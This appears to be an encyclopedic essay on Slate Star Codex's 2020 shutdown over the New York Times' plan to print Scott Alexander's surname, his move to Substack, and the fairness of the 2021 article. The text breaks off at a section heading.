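# Slate Star Codex and Astral Codex Ten: the 2020 shutdown and the move to Substack

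## What happened between June 2020 and February 2021

Slate Star Codex (SSC) was a blog on psychiatry, science, politics and artificial intelligence. A psychiatrist in California wrote it under the name Scott Alexander from February 2013 to June 2020. He deleted it after a New York Times reporter told him that an article about the blog would include his surname. Seven months later he began a successor, Astral Codex Ten (ACX), on Substack, a company that hosts newsletters and blogs and handles their paid subscriptions. He gave his full name in the post that announced his return. The Times published its article about three weeks later.

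### The blog and its readers

SSC grew out of the rationalist community, which formed in the late 2000s among the readers and writers of two blogs, Overcoming Bias and LessWrong. The economist Robin Hanson wrote for Overcoming Bias, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, founded LessWrong as an offshoot of it in 2009. Members are interested in reasoning well, which for them means weighing evidence by the rules of probability and watching for habitual errors in thinking. They also care about the future of AI, including the risk of catastrophe. Many live around San Francisco, and many also belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort.

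Alexander wrote for LessWrong before he set up SSC on his own WordPress site. He wrote many long posts, and an e-book of them all runs to more than nine thousand pages. He reviewed books and medical literature, published short stories, and wrote political essays that won him both admirers and enemies. In *Meditations on Moloch* he argued that many human problems, including the risks of AI, come from situations in which everyone acts sensibly but ends up worse off. In March 2020 he read through the studies on face masks and concluded, against official American advice at the time, that masks probably gave ordinary people some protection from the coronavirus.

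Readers came for the comments as much as for the posts. Alexander told the Washington Free Beacon, a conservative American news site, that SSC had roughly 20,000 visits a day and between 100 and 1,000 comments on each post. He also regularly published open threads, where readers could discuss any subject with each other. By 2020 the audience extended well beyond the rationalists, especially into the technology industry.

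Scott Alexander's pseudonym consists of his first and middle names. He left out his surname only to stop the average patient or employer from finding the blog within five seconds of googling him. According to *Still Alive*, his return post of January 2021, he had blogged under his real name in the early 2010s, and an interviewer for a psychiatry job found that blog and asked pointed questions about whether it made him unprofessional. He did not get the job, so he deleted the blog and started again under the pseudonym. *Statement on New York Times Article*, a post of February 2021, gives a simpler account, in which he had used the two names since college. He knew that his full name was easy to discover, since he had published papers under it and a few hostile readers had found it and taunted him with it.

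### The reporter and the deletion

By early June 2020, Cade Metz, a technology reporter at the Times, was interviewing people connected to the blog. According to *Still Alive*, the idea came from an SSC reader, who had told a Times reporter that the blog would make a good story. Metz called Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas who knew Metz from his reporting on quantum computing. In *Pseudonymity as a trivial concession to genius*, Aaronson wrote that they spent a couple of hours on the phone discussing the community and its history. He also described "a huge panic" among rationalists when word of the story got around, since many expected a hostile piece. Aaronson told them that Metz meant well and that they should talk to him.

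Some readers later suspected that the Times was retaliating against Alexander for a 4 June post in which he attacked paywalls on news sites. Alexander rejected this theory when he returned, and the dates also count against it. A commenter on Aaronson's blog reported that Jacob Falkovich, another rationalist writer, said Metz had interviewed him on 1 June, three days before the post.

In the post that replaced the blog, Alexander (2020) wrote that Metz had promised "a mostly positive piece" about how SSC was a gathering place for people in tech and had been ahead of the curve on some aspects of the coronavirus. In *A grand anticlimax*, Aaronson (2021) recalled Metz telling him in June that he wanted to write the story partly because of the rationalists' early warnings about covid.

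According to Alexander, his interview with Metz never got past his first question, which was whether the article would include his real name. Metz had already discovered it. Alexander explained his objections, which concerned his patients, his job and his safety. Metz consulted his editor, Alexander said, and then told him that the article could not run without the name. "He said he was really sorry about this and I believe him," Alexander told the Washington Free Beacon. Neither Metz nor his editor replied to the site's questions. A Times spokeswoman said that the paper does not comment on what it may or may not publish, but that its goal with "newsworthy or influential figures" is to give readers all the accurate and relevant information it can.

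Alexander then told the Times that he would delete the blog unless it promised to leave his name out. He gave the paper very little time because he feared that, with more than a day's warning, it could publish while he waited. He later apologised for this and conceded that it must have felt like a bizarre ultimatum.

On the evening of Monday 22 June he took down all 1,557 posts. Some sources say 23 June, the date of the podcast version of his explanation and the morning Aaronson and many others woke up to the news. He replaced the blog with a single post whose title began "NYT Is Threatening My Safety By Revealing My Real Name". In it he accused the paper of planning to doxx him, or publish identifying details about him against his wishes. Part of the dispute is whether that word applies when a newspaper names the subject of an article.

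### The response

By Alexander's count, 513,000 people read the post, many times the blog's usual daily traffic. The New Yorker, Reason and the Daily Beast covered the affair. Two prediction sites opened markets on whether the Times would name him. Aaronson, who considered Alexander a friend, compared a permanent loss of the blog to John Stuart Mill or Mark Twain burning their collected works, though he added that backups existed.

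Supporters organised a petition asking only that the Times respect Alexander's wish to leave his real name out of the planned piece. It began as two petitions, which their organisers combined within days. The psychologist Steven Pinker and the investor Paul Graham signed early, and the philosopher Peter Singer signed too. Alexander put the final number of signatures at 7,500, while Aaronson, who also signed, put it at 8,000.

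Readers also cancelled their subscriptions to the Times, though it is unclear how many. Alexander wrote "hundreds (thousands?)", and his best evidence was a story that the paper's customer service agents had started asking callers, before they could explain, whether this was about "that blog thing".

In the deletion post, Alexander asked readers to politely email an editor on the Times's technology desk. He assumed that an editor at a large newspaper would have staff to sort her mail, as a senator does. She did not, and between several hundred and several thousand messages went to her own work inbox. He also apologised for this in *Still Alive*, where he called it "probably pretty harrowing".

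Reporters at the Times argued over whether Alexander needed anonymity at all. Alexander also heard from people the paper had approached that its choice of sources had changed. Before the deletion, Metz had spoken mostly to sympathetic sources. The following week, Alexander wrote, the paper turned to people who disliked him and asked them leading questions. He thought the change could be innocent. He suggested that reporters might have wondered what a man who deletes his life's work has to hide, or might have planned from the start to interview friendly sources first and critics later.

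### Seven months without a blog

The New York Times did not publish its article that summer. On 21 July Alexander added a note to the deletion post saying that he was now "cautiously optimistic that the Times has changed their mind" and that readers no longer needed to write to anyone. A member of an early-retirement forum copied the note into the thread *RIP Slate Star Codex* and noticed that the old posts were back. In *kjz s shortform*, a series of short notes on LessWrong, kjz mentioned only that some recent articles had returned, so Alexander may have restored the archive in stages. Comments stayed closed. While restoring the posts, Alexander accidentally sent about three hundred emails to each of five thousand people.

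The archive was back, but without new open threads the regular commenters had nowhere to meet. Over the summer, some of them gathered on a new forum, Data Secrets Lox, whose name is an anagram of Slate Star Codex. It worked as one permanent open thread, with many of the same people and similar customs. On The Motte, another forum that descends from SSC's readership, a user in the *Live Presidential Debate Thread* recalled that most of the founding members came from the blog's open threads and its discussion board on Reddit. Another user there described Data Secrets Lox as leaning right, though perhaps less than The Motte. Alexander recommended Data Secrets Lox to readers who missed the old threads.

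He made that recommendation in September 2020, in his first long update since the deletion. He had heard nothing from the Times and would have assumed it had dropped the story, but in August it had asked an acquaintance of his for another interview. It had given him no assurance about his name. His protest had also backfired in one respect, because now that everyone knew he cared about his privacy, people were posting his surname on Twitter to harass him. "At this point I think maintaining anonymity is a losing battle", he wrote, in a passage that a member of *RIP Slate Star Codex* reproduced.

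Scott Alexander had begun preparing to be a public figure. He and his employer had agreed that he would gradually leave his job. He might open his own practice and concentrate on medication, since he thought psychotherapy was the part of his work hardest to reconcile with being publicly known. He was also negotiating with Substack, whose offer he called extremely generous but could not describe because of a confidentiality agreement. He expected to resume blogging between October and January, and asked readers to keep respecting his anonymity until then. After that he would care less about it, though he meant to keep writing under that name.

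### The return and the article

Scott Alexander returned to blogging on 21 January 2021. The new blog's title, Astral Codex Ten, is an exact anagram of his pen name. He announced it in *Still Alive*, a long post that is comic in some places and angry in others. Near the end, he wrote, "My name is Scott Siskind".

Alexander had taken advice on his security from people more famous than himself, and had concluded that he had never been very well protected. He had left his job because strangers were already calling his employers to get him fired. They had been willing to try to make it work, but he did not want to put them through more of it. He had lost a five-digit sum in advertising and reader donations. Substack had persuaded him that he could earn a decent living from the blog, and with that income to rely on, he was starting Lorien Psychiatry, a practice that would try to treat uninsured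 patients for a quarter of what others charged. He could now advertise it under his own name, though he would not take readers of the blog as patients.

When he wrote this, Alexander believed that the Times had dropped the story. He told his readers that the paper "did the right thing and decided not to publish the article", and that he had only minor complaints left. Three weeks later he gave a darker account, writing that people "in the know" had warned him the Times would publish something as negative as possible as soon as it had an excuse. He said he had come back under his real name so as not to live under a constant threat of exposure. He may have believed both things at different times, but the January post shows little sign that he expected the article.

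The New York Times published Cade Metz's article, "Silicon Valley's Safe Space", on 13 February 2021. It used Alexander's full name, which he had revealed himself twenty-three days earlier. Alexander thought the article was very negative, and many of his readers agreed.

In June 2020 the Times planned to print Alexander's full name, and he deleted the blog to prevent it. He published the name himself in January 2021, and the Times printed it only after that. Aaronson, who followed the affair from the first phone calls, gives the same sequence in *A grand anticlimax*. Retellings sometimes reverse the order and say that Alexander deleted the blog because the Times had printed his name. Anyone could already find the name through Google before January, as Reason's *What The New York Times' Hit Piece on Slate Star Codex Says* pointed out.

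Alexander posted his reply to the article within about a day. He asked readers not to make trouble for Metz, who he suspected had not wanted to write the piece that way, and said normal posting would resume on Monday.

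## Should the newspaper have printed his name?

Scott Alexander had already published his surname before the February article repeated it, so the argument is about what Metz and his editor planned in June 2020, when Alexander was still asking them to leave it out.

### Alexander's reasons

Alexander's first reason was his patients. *Still Alive* explains that a therapist ought to be a blank slate onto which patients can project a distant father or an abusive boyfriend, which works badly if they know the therapist as a person. When a patient asked one of his teachers about a picture of his children in his office, the teacher took it home that night and never displayed anything personal there again. Alexander thought this extreme. In the deletion post, quoted at length in The Daily Wire's *New York Times Says It Will Out Blogger, Causing Him To Shutter*, he said he was not one of the profession's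 big sticklers, but he did object to a newspaper telling his patients where to find his blog. His patients ranged from far-left anarchists to "far-right gun nuts", and he doubted that they could all work with him normally once he was a national news figure.

He also feared for his job. The interviewer who had questioned him about his first blog turned him down, as did several other employers he had expected to hire him. He got no training place that year and nearly gave up medicine. Clinics hired him the following year, after he had deleted the blog, and he became convinced that his career depended on staying anonymous. If his present clinic decided he was a liability, he wrote, hundreds of patients would be in a dangerous position while it found them other doctors.

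Some people had threatened to kill Alexander, and someone on an anti-psychiatry forum had offered a bounty for information that could bring him down. Readers who disliked the blog had phoned his workplace pretending to be dissatisfied patients. Someone had also "swatted" an SSC commenter, making a false report to send armed police to the commenter's home. The commenter blamed this on having used a real name on the blog.

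Alexander heard that some Times reporters had said in internal debates that everyone on the internet gets death threats, that he had offered no proof his were credible, and that a well-off psychiatrist could find another job. Advisers urged him to fight back by releasing the threats and playing up the danger. He declined, partly because he thought the reporters had a point. His security had always been poor, and anonymity let him "feel safe and comfortable" but probably wasn't needed to keep him alive. He wrote that he felt bad admitting this, as though he had recruited his readers on false pretences.

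Alexander rejected the idea that he had to prove that being named would harm him. He compared the paper to a bully who agrees not to kick a man only if the man can produce a doctor's note showing that the kick would do lasting damage. He believed that writers have a right to a pseudonym unless there is a compelling public interest in naming them. Graduate students, transgender bloggers and a far-left writer worried about employers had all sent him similar stories, and he wanted a rule that would protect them without first judging how much each would suffer.

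Tanner Greer (2021), in *The Framers and the Framed*, made a narrower argument. Codes of ethics for therapists warn against "dual relationships", in which a client also knows the therapist in some other capacity. A patient who is a devoted reader or hater of the therapist's blog is close to being in one. Greer therefore thought a psychiatrist could lead an online community only by keeping the two identities separate. He expected that Alexander would eventually have had to pick one role, "but that should have been his decision", and he saw nothing that entitled a newspaper to decide when. Greer is not neutral, since he helped organise the petition. But Alexander's concessions weaken his argument less than most, because it doesn't depend on the death threats being credible or the name being a well-kept secret.

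### Metz's reasons

Metz defended naming Alexander in a March 2024 conversation with the rationalist blogger Zack M. Davis, who published it as *My Interview With Cade Metz on His Reporting About Slate Star Codex*. Davis asked what public interest there had been in the surname. Metz replied that if Alexander were "just some random guy in the street", nobody would write about him and the question would not come up. But Alexander was influential and therefore worth writing about, and Metz said a reporter in that case withholds facts only for a really good reason, such as the subject being in a war zone or in real danger. The Times had "countless discussions" about whether Alexander had such a reason. Davis completed Metz's point by saying that being a psychiatrist is not the equivalent of being in a war zone.

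Metz did not dispute this. He said Alexander had argued that naming him would violate the ethics of Alexander's profession, "but that's his issue, not mine". In Metz's view, Alexander had chosen to be a very popular blogger, and his name was obvious because Metz had found it in less than five minutes. Metz argued that a newspaper that leaves out obvious things no longer serves its purpose of telling people the truth.

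This view is coherent, and many reporters would recognise it, but it leaves out Alexander's own safety. Alexander says he raised concerns with Metz about both his safety and his patients, yet Metz mentions only the patients in his answer to Davis. Metz may have thought the danger to Alexander too slight to count, as some of his colleagues did, but he did not say so.

Other journalists wrote to Alexander that reporting consists largely of disclosing what its subjects would rather hide, and that reporters have long guessed at who was behind famous pseudonyms. They mentioned Deep Throat, the secret source in the Watergate scandal, and Satoshi Nakamoto, the unknown inventor of Bitcoin. They argued that a blogger with enough important readers surely stops being a private hobbyist at some point and becomes a public figure like Nakamoto.

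Alexander admitted he had never thought to question this tradition, and then rejected all of it, including the Nakamoto case. The precedent he cited was Richard Horton, a British police officer whose anonymous blog won the Orwell Prize. The Times of London, which is unrelated to the New York Times, exposed Horton in 2009 after hacking his email, and his chief made him delete the blog. Jackson (2020), in *Why is the New York Times threatening to reveal blogger Scott Alexander's*, published in the British magazine the New Statesman, thought Horton's case a poor match because Alexander was not a whistleblower and could have written most of his work without being a psychiatrist.

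The journalists' examples do not fit this case well either. People wanted to know who Deep Throat was because his position helped them judge whether to believe him, and the identity of Bitcoin's inventor, Satoshi Nakamoto, is a mystery in its own right. Nobody was wondering who wrote SSC for either reason. Alexander also never said what would count as a compelling public interest. If naming the inventor of Bitcoin does not qualify, very little will, and reporters would have to withhold many true and easily discovered facts whenever someone asked.

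### A name that anyone could find

Jackson took about half an hour to find the surname and guessed that many people would need no more than five minutes. Alexander and Metz largely agree that it was easy to find.

But Metz, Jackson and the trolls all started from the blog and looked for the man. A patient would start with the doctor's name, so the time Metz's search took doesn't show how easily a patient could find the blog. When Alexander scrubbed his first blog from the web, he left up some older pages that mentioned his real name, so that a casual searcher would find those instead of SSC. A Times article with his full name in it would have undone this, since it would probably have become the first thing anyone saw. Sebastian Benthall, whom Greer quotes, described the naming as a significant shift in "what information was public, and to whom". A commenter under Davis's interview said a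 patient would have needed the full name and more than five minutes to discover that the blog existed.

Another commenter there defended naming Alexander better than Metz did. The commenter argued that patients find it hard to judge the quality of therapy, so they may have a legitimate interest in what their therapist says in public. If a white-supremacist politician spent half the week treating patients under another name, those patients would surely want to know. This is a reasonable argument for telling Alexander's patients about SSC, but it is based on what is good for patients, which Metz had said was not his concern.

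People also disagreed about whether "doxxing" was the right word. In The Daily Beast's *The Latest Squabble Inside The New York Times*, several Times employees objected to it because doxxers reveal a name to encourage harassment, which was not the paper's aim. Alexander largely agreed about the aim. He thought nobody at the Times had borne him ill will, at least at first, but his use of the word didn't imply any. The dispute matters little here, because a patient could find the blog whatever the reporter intended.

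### Influence

To show Davis that Alexander was influential, Metz pointed out that SSC appears in OpenAI's response to a lawsuit from Elon Musk, one of the company's founders. It does appear there, though its role is small. OpenAI answered Musk in March 2024 by publishing old emails, including one in which Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, told Musk that it would make sense to become less open as AI came closer. Internal Tech Emails, a site that collects such correspondence, reproduces the message that started the exchange. It is signed "Demis", evidently Demis Hassabis of the rival laboratory DeepMind. He warned that OpenAI's approach might increase the risk to the world and linked to an SSC post from December 2015 on whether AI should be open. Musk forwarded the message, and Sutskever replied to the post's argument.

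The blog's name appears only in a web address in a third party's email. Still, the heads of two leading AI laboratories were arguing over one of its posts, and Metz was right that SSC deserved an article. But none of these readers needed the surname to take the argument seriously, and the emails can't have influenced the 2020 decision, because OpenAI released them only in 2024.

Alexander objected that writers do not choose to become influential, since a blog can gain readers gradually until it matters. The journalists who wrote to him kept mentioning that Paul Graham was a reader, and he asked whether Graham was some kind of basilisk whose gaze turned other people into fair game. His point applies better to a student with a small blog that a billionaire happens to like than to Alexander, who had spent seven years writing about politics and medicine for a large and growing audience.

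In the LessWrong comments on the interview, one reader argued that influential people can usually recover from such setbacks. Alexander had ended up better off than before, the reader said, so perhaps the Times had judged his position more accurately than he had. Others answered that he had already suffered much of the harm by leaving his job beforehand, and that a person who recovers well from an injury was still injured. The outcome doesn't show who was right, because nobody knows what would have happened if Alexander had stayed at the clinic and taken no precautions.

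### Whether the Times had a rule

Metz told Alexander in 2020 that using real names was Times policy, which he could not change. Four other Times journalists then wrote to Alexander, offering to explain the paper's standards. One thought Metz was following the rules, another that he was flagrantly breaking them, and another that no rules applied, while the fourth gave a different account. Former employees' accounts also differed. In posts that the Washington Free Beacon saw, an editor suggested that some Times writers "make up unbreakable rules" without consulting their editors, while a photographer had always understood that the paper called people whatever they wanted to be called.

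The Times had been flexible about naming people. The Free Beacon found that it had referred to the podcaster Virgil Texas by that pseudonym in a profile of the left-wing podcast Chapo Trap House, and had quoted a baseball analyst known only as Tom Tango. In 2015 it had granted anonymity to a woman "because she has always wanted to be an anonymous source". Most awkwardly, an SSC commenter who goes by "bean" said that Metz had approached him for an interview for the Slate Star Codex story and readily agreed to use his pseudonym.

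The Times has strict written rules on anonymity, which it tightened in 2016. As Jackson pointed out, though, they mainly cover sources who want to comment on somebody else without being named, and contain little about the subjects of articles. For subjects, the paper seems to have relied on judgement. Keys (2020), in *Popular science blog closes after New York Times journalist threatens to blow*, cited a 2017 essay in which Philip Corbett, then the paper's standards editor, listed people worried about their safety among the hard cases and wrote that "no set of guidelines can cover every situation".

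Alexander guessed that reporters had a guideline to name their subjects unless they belonged to a few sympathetic categories, such as sex workers, and that his editor applied it strictly. This fits the evidence better than a firm rule or malice does. It also fits what Metz told Davis, since editors do not need countless discussions about a case that a rule has already decided. If Alexander was right, he had good reason to feel misled by the word "policy", because the paper could have left his name out and decided not to.

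A later case makes Metz's defence harder to sustain. *Times Mamdani Article Using Hacked Documents from White Supremacist Draws Outcry* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2025) reports that in July 2025 the Times used hacked university records in a story about Zohran Mamdani, then a candidate for mayor of New York. The records came through a blogger who calls himself Crémieux. The Times agreed to withhold his real name, although the Guardian had printed it that March. According to CJR, editors later changed the passage to acknowledge that his identity "has been made public elsewhere". According to The Week's *The New York Times plays defense after publishing leaked Mamdani college application*, a senior editor, Patrick Healy, defended the pseudonym as a way for readers to learn more about the man. Crémieux was a source who could bargain with the records, while Alexander was the subject of a story,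 and newspapers treat the two differently. Even so, the Times left out a name that was already public, and its editors evidently thought the story still served its purpose without it.

### What the surname would have added

Alexander did not mind the Times reporting that he was a psychiatrist in his thirties who lived in Oakland, which his About page had said for years. If readers wanted assurance that someone giving medical opinions was a doctor, Metz could have checked and told them. Nothing else in a friendly article about an early warning on the coronavirus seems to have depended on his surname.

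One reader commenting on Davis's interview thought an article that withheld the name would be close to nonsense. The reader argued that print journalism gives a person's title, first name and surname, and that a paper looks foolish if it hides the name of someone readers can identify with two searches. Another replied that newspapers write about Charlie Sheen all the time without mentioning that his legal name is Carlos Estévez. The second reader has the stronger argument, since the New Yorker profiled the blog that July without printing his surname.

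Jackson was more cautious than most of Alexander's defenders. He wrote that the Times might have believed the name was essential to its unpublished story, and that outsiders had only Alexander's word about what the story was. Still, from what he knew, he could not see how including the name justified the damage it might do. Four years later, Metz was asked about the name directly and had plenty of room to explain what readers would have gained from it. He answered that Alexander was important and that his name was easy to find, but neither point explains why anyone needed to know it.

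### The deletion as a strategy

In June 2020 Alexander deleted his blog to stop the Times from running its story. "If there's no blog, there's no story," he wrote in the deletion post, and if the Times ran one anyway, it would have to discuss its own treatment of bloggers. By January he had a more theoretical defence, that when the same players meet repeatedly, accepting a loss now can make the other side behave better next time. Sometimes, he wrote, one has to be "a crazy bastard so people won't walk all over you". Greer applied this argument to the whole community. He thought that reporters at the Times hold so much power over the people they write about that only the prospect of retaliation keeps them careful, and he had little sympathy for editors who complained about angry email.

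A threat works in this way only if the people making the decision hear it in time to give in, and suffer the consequences if they refuse. Alexander's threat met neither condition very well. He gave the Times very little warning, and later accepted that he could have let it think for longer. Much of the burden then fell on customer service staff and on the inbox of a single editor, to whom he apologised. He bore a good deal of it himself, including the loss of the job he had been trying to protect.

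The protest also spread Alexander's full name, which hostile strangers began posting on Twitter. Alexander called this the Streisand effect, after Barbra Streisand, whose lawsuit over a photograph of her house made the photograph famous. Deleting the blog also weakened his position by Metz's own test, because Metz told Davis that the deletion had made Alexander's influence "super clear".

Deleting the blog gave Alexander nearly eight months to rearrange his life and then publish his name himself. That is part of what Greer thought the Times had no right to take from him, though Alexander would hardly have chosen that year to do it. It is less clear that he deterred anyone. In his February reply, he wrote that the paper had backed off "briefly as I stopped publishing". If that is why it waited, the deletion worked only because there was no longer a blog to write about, and it would keep working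 only while he stayed quiet.

Alexander had also hoped that the Times would rethink its policies. Metz said in 2024 that he had needed the whole experience to understand how much this kind of privacy meant to Alexander and the rationalists, but he still thought there were better ways to handle the disagreement and still defended the decision to use the name. Alexander had more success with other journalists. CoinDesk, a cryptocurrency news site, used his case to explain why it respects pseudonyms, which are common in that business. In *The Slate Star Codex saga proves a new blasphemy code is emerging*, Perry (2021) told New Statesman readers that his real name was now public but that she would not use it.

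## Was the February 2021 article fair?

In "Silicon Valley's Safe Space", Metz described SSC as "a window into the Silicon Valley psyche". He wrote that the people who run technology companies read it, and that their decisions eventually affect millions. He also wrote that its commenters included white supremacists and neo-fascists and that, according to one regular, only "social justice warriors" struggled to be heard. Aaronson took the article's thesis to be that rationalism is a "gateway drug" to dangerous beliefs. He agreed in one sense, since some people who are taught to think for themselves will think bad things.

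In his reply, Alexander disputed four claims, about Charles Murray, feminists, women in technology and his links to right-wing figures. He stopped short of accusing the Times of lying. He wrote that if the paper was truthful, it was truthful in the same way as a joke summary of *The Wizard of Oz* in which a girl kills the first person she meets, then joins three strangers to kill again. Aaronson also found no false statements in the article, but he did find constant insinuation. The dispute is therefore mostly about whether Metz misled readers with statements that were each true.

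### The blog and the technology industry

Matthew Yglesias, a political writer who liked SSC without sharing its outlook, criticized the article's reasoning in the Slow Boring post *In defense of interesting writing on controversial topics*. In his summary, the article's argument was that Silicon Valley must be a hotbed of racism and sexism because some influential people there read the blog and Alexander has written things about race and gender that progressives dislike. Yglesias objected that this doesn't follow, because people read plenty of things they disagree with. He added that the readership went well beyond technology. The journalists Ezra Klein and Ross Douthat read SSC, and David Brooks had quoted Alexander in the Times itself.

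Noah Smith, who writes about economics, tested the claim with numbers in his newsletter, Noahpinion (2021). The San Francisco Bay Area has about 387,000 technology workers, and Alexander's 2020 reader survey drew about 8,000 responses. If the blog had four times that many regular readers, and all of them were Bay Area technology workers, they would make up 8.3% of that workforce. Only about 40% of respondents worked in the computer industry, which would lower the figure to roughly 3%. Smith also pointed out that the internet industry gave 92% of its 2020 political donations to Democrats.

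These figures are good evidence against the claim that SSC shaped the industry as a whole, but weaker evidence against Metz, who was mainly writing about the people at the top. He quoted Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, calling the blog essential reading among "the people inventing the future", and named Paul Graham and Patrick Collison, the chief executive of the payments company Stripe, as readers. Smith accepted that Altman and Graham were big fans but wanted much more evidence that the blog had influenced people like them.

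The technology reporter Eric Newcomer defended Metz on this point in his *Weekend reading*. He argued that investors such as Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen have great power but rarely set out their politics in public, so reporters look for clues in a blog that their circle reads. Newcomer admitted that this can seem "a little specious", and it does. Metz's evidence about Andreessen was that Andreessen followed the blog on Twitter, which is a reason to ask him what he believes but is very weak evidence of his views.

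Metz also left out or barely mentioned things that would have given readers a different impression. He didn't mention the early warnings about covid that had helped draw him to the story, and he gave effective altruism half a sentence. Yglesias thought the movement far more radical than anything Metz criticised, because its followers regard most of what people give to churches, the arts and local causes as frivolous compared with malaria nets and vitamin supplements for African children.

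### Charles Murray

Two sentences in the article caused the most anger. In the first, Metz wrote that Alexander had "aligned himself with" Charles Murray in one post, and identified Murray as having suggested in the 1994 book *The Bell Curve* that race and IQ are linked. In the second, he wrote that another post had mentioned Murray's view that Black people are "genetically less intelligent".

The two posts appeared more than a year apart. *Patrons Only*, the notes to an episode of the podcast Blocked and Reported, identifies the first as a May 2016 post about poverty and the second as "Against Murderism", from June 2017. The paragraph about Murray in the poverty post doesn't mention race. In it, Alexander doubted that a 55-year-old truck driver from Kentucky could learn to code for a living. He wrote that Murray shared this doubt, and that Murray's solution was a guaranteed basic income,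 "and I guess that's mine too".

In the post that discusses Murray, Alexander wrote that neither he nor Murray "would dare reduce all class differences to heredity", which implies that both thought heredity explained some of them. Aaronson called the position "hereditarian leftism", roughly the view that people are born with different abilities and that society should therefore look after those who do badly. In his reply, Alexander said he had agreed with Murray that poverty was bad. This understates their agreement by leaving out heredity, and a reader commenting on Davis's interview said the full quotation had surprised them for this reason.

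Even so, the first sentence omits that the agreement was about welfare payments. It describes Murray only by his work on race, and the second sentence gives his most offensive belief. Robby Soave of Reason thought anyone reading the two together would conclude that Alexander agreed with Murray about race, and it is hard to read them any other way.

In 2024, Davis asked Metz whether he accepted that a writer can agree with someone on one subject without sharing that person's other views. Metz did, but he said that what he had written was also true, that Alexander and the community often discussed these subjects, and that he had done much more reporting than appeared in the story.

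Some of the rationalists who commented on the interview sided with Metz. One wrote that Alexander has no grounds for complaint because he holds the view Metz hinted at, even if the post Metz cited doesn't prove it. Others replied that Metz still needed good evidence, even if the claim was true. If he had better material, he could have printed it, and without it readers came away with "a vague association between Scott and racism" and no idea of what he thought. The second group is right about the article. Yglesias, who is outside the community, made a similar complaint, since he easily found posts in which Alexander was openly provocative about race. In one of them, Alexander calculated that the bus fares people paid to get to Black Lives Matter protests could have saved ten times as many black lives as the protests did, if the money had gone to a malaria charity. Metz could have quoted that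 in full and let readers react to what Alexander actually wrote.

### The 2014 email

Shortly after the article was published, Topher Brennan posted screenshots of a private email that Alexander had apparently written in 2014. According to Newcomer, it showed Alexander planning to embrace some reactionary ideas quietly while keeping his distance from reactionaries in public. It also suggested that he might believe in "human biodiversity", a theory of inborn differences between human groups that many people regard as racism under a new name. Brennan later deleted the screenshots but told Newcomer that they were "100% real". Alexander declined to comment when Newcomer asked whether he disputed the email. Nobody seems to have credibly denied it since.

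Newcomer thought the email confirmed that Metz had been right to look into the people around the blog. The email does weaken the argument that the Murray passage gave readers a wholly false impression. But it surfaced after publication, and an article should be judged on the evidence it gives its readers.

The email also drew attention to a gap in Alexander's rebuttal, where he had explained what the two posts were about but not what he believed. Within days he returned to *The Bell Curve* in a review of Freddie deBoer's *The Cult of Smart*. He repeated that a journalist had "dishonestly spliced my words", then responded to the complaint that he had dodged the larger question. He said that he had never read Murray's book, that surveys of experts had alarmed him by showing more support for its thesis than he expected, and that he had changed his mind too often to have a settled view. He wrote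 that he was far less sure of any of it than he was that all human beings are morally equal. This answer is more candid than his first, though people who believe the email will probably find it incomplete.

### Feminists and women in technology

Metz wrote that Alexander had described some feminists as something close to Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Alexander replied that he had made the comparison in 2014 about a specific group, whom he accused of taunting people until they were traumatised and suicidal. Critics had quoted the sentence so often that by 2017 he had crossed it out and added a request to stop taking it out of context. He complained that Metz had many other posts to choose from. "Some feminists" is accurate, and Metz was free to quote a sentence that Alexander had crossed out. But he should have told readers that it was crossed out and whom Alexander had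 meant.

The passage on women in technology appears to contain a plain error. Metz connected an SSC post, "Gender Imbalances Are Mostly Not Due To Offensive Attitudes", with a memo for which Google had fired the engineer James Damore. He wrote that Damore had attributed the low number of women in technical jobs to biological differences, "not anything else". Soave pointed out that the memo was full of qualifications, such as "may in part explain", so Aaronson's judgement that nothing in the article was false seems a little generous.

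Alexander said that his argument was about differences in interest between men and women, and that he had found no average difference in ability. He wrote that high school computer science classes are already about 80% male, about the same share as at the large technology companies, so most of the gap must open before any employer can discriminate. He added that the Times had praised the studies he relied on.

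Elizabeth Spiers, who co-founded the gossip site Gawker, didn't accept in *My New Band Is* that girls simply lose interest. She wrote that other people discourage them, that they have few role models, and that failure has worse consequences for them in a subject that people learn by failing repeatedly. This is a serious objection to Alexander's theory, and his statistic about high schools doesn't rebut it, because discouragement could begin well before high school. The objection doesn't help Metz much, since he made the case by comparing Alexander with Damore and then misdescribed Damore.

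### Links to the right

Alexander's last rebuttal dealt with his connections to Thiel and other right-wing figures in Silicon Valley. He said he had met Thiel once, at a party, where they exchanged about two sentences. He said he had never met the others Metz named, and had written 30,000 words condemning the ideas of one of them. He described himself as a Democrat who had voted for Joe Biden, and guessed that most people are a few acquaintances away from a Trump supporter.

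Metz also noted that SSC had linked to the blog of Nick Land, a British philosopher and a leading figure in neoreaction, a small online movement that rejects democracy. Aaronson and Soave answered that the link dated from before Land became a neoreactionary, when he was known for writing about AI. They seem to have the dates wrong, because Land published his best-known neoreactionary essay, "The Dark Enlightenment", in 2012, a year before SSC began. A better defence is that a link on a blog is a recommendation to read something, and Alexander regularly recommended people he disagreed with.

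The comment section is harder to defend. Even Smith, who rejected the article's main argument, thought Alexander should have banned the Nazis long before. Aaronson thought Alexander's patience with people on the right was useful because it had persuaded some of them not to vote for Trump. Aaronson had discussed this with Metz at length, but the article included none of it.

A writer at Mere Orthodoxy, a Christian magazine, called the article a hit piece. The writer wanted to fight Land and the neoreactionaries as hard as possible, but would not have treated the ideas of "my worst enemies" the way Metz treated those of Alexander's circle.

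### Kelsey Piper

One of Metz's sources was Kelsey Piper, a Vox journalist and rationalist. Metz wrote that she felt it could be unfair to discuss both critics and supporters of the blog, and that she said he needed to prove statistically which side was right. Davis told Metz that she could not have meant this, and guessed that she wanted Metz to judge which criticisms were sound before printing them. Metz answered that he had checked the passage with her before publication and that she had objected only afterward.

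Davis wasn't part of the original conversation, so he was reconstructing her meaning from how rationalists usually talk. Still, his version is much more plausible as something a working journalist would say. Metz could have settled the matter by quoting her directly.

### The New Yorker profile

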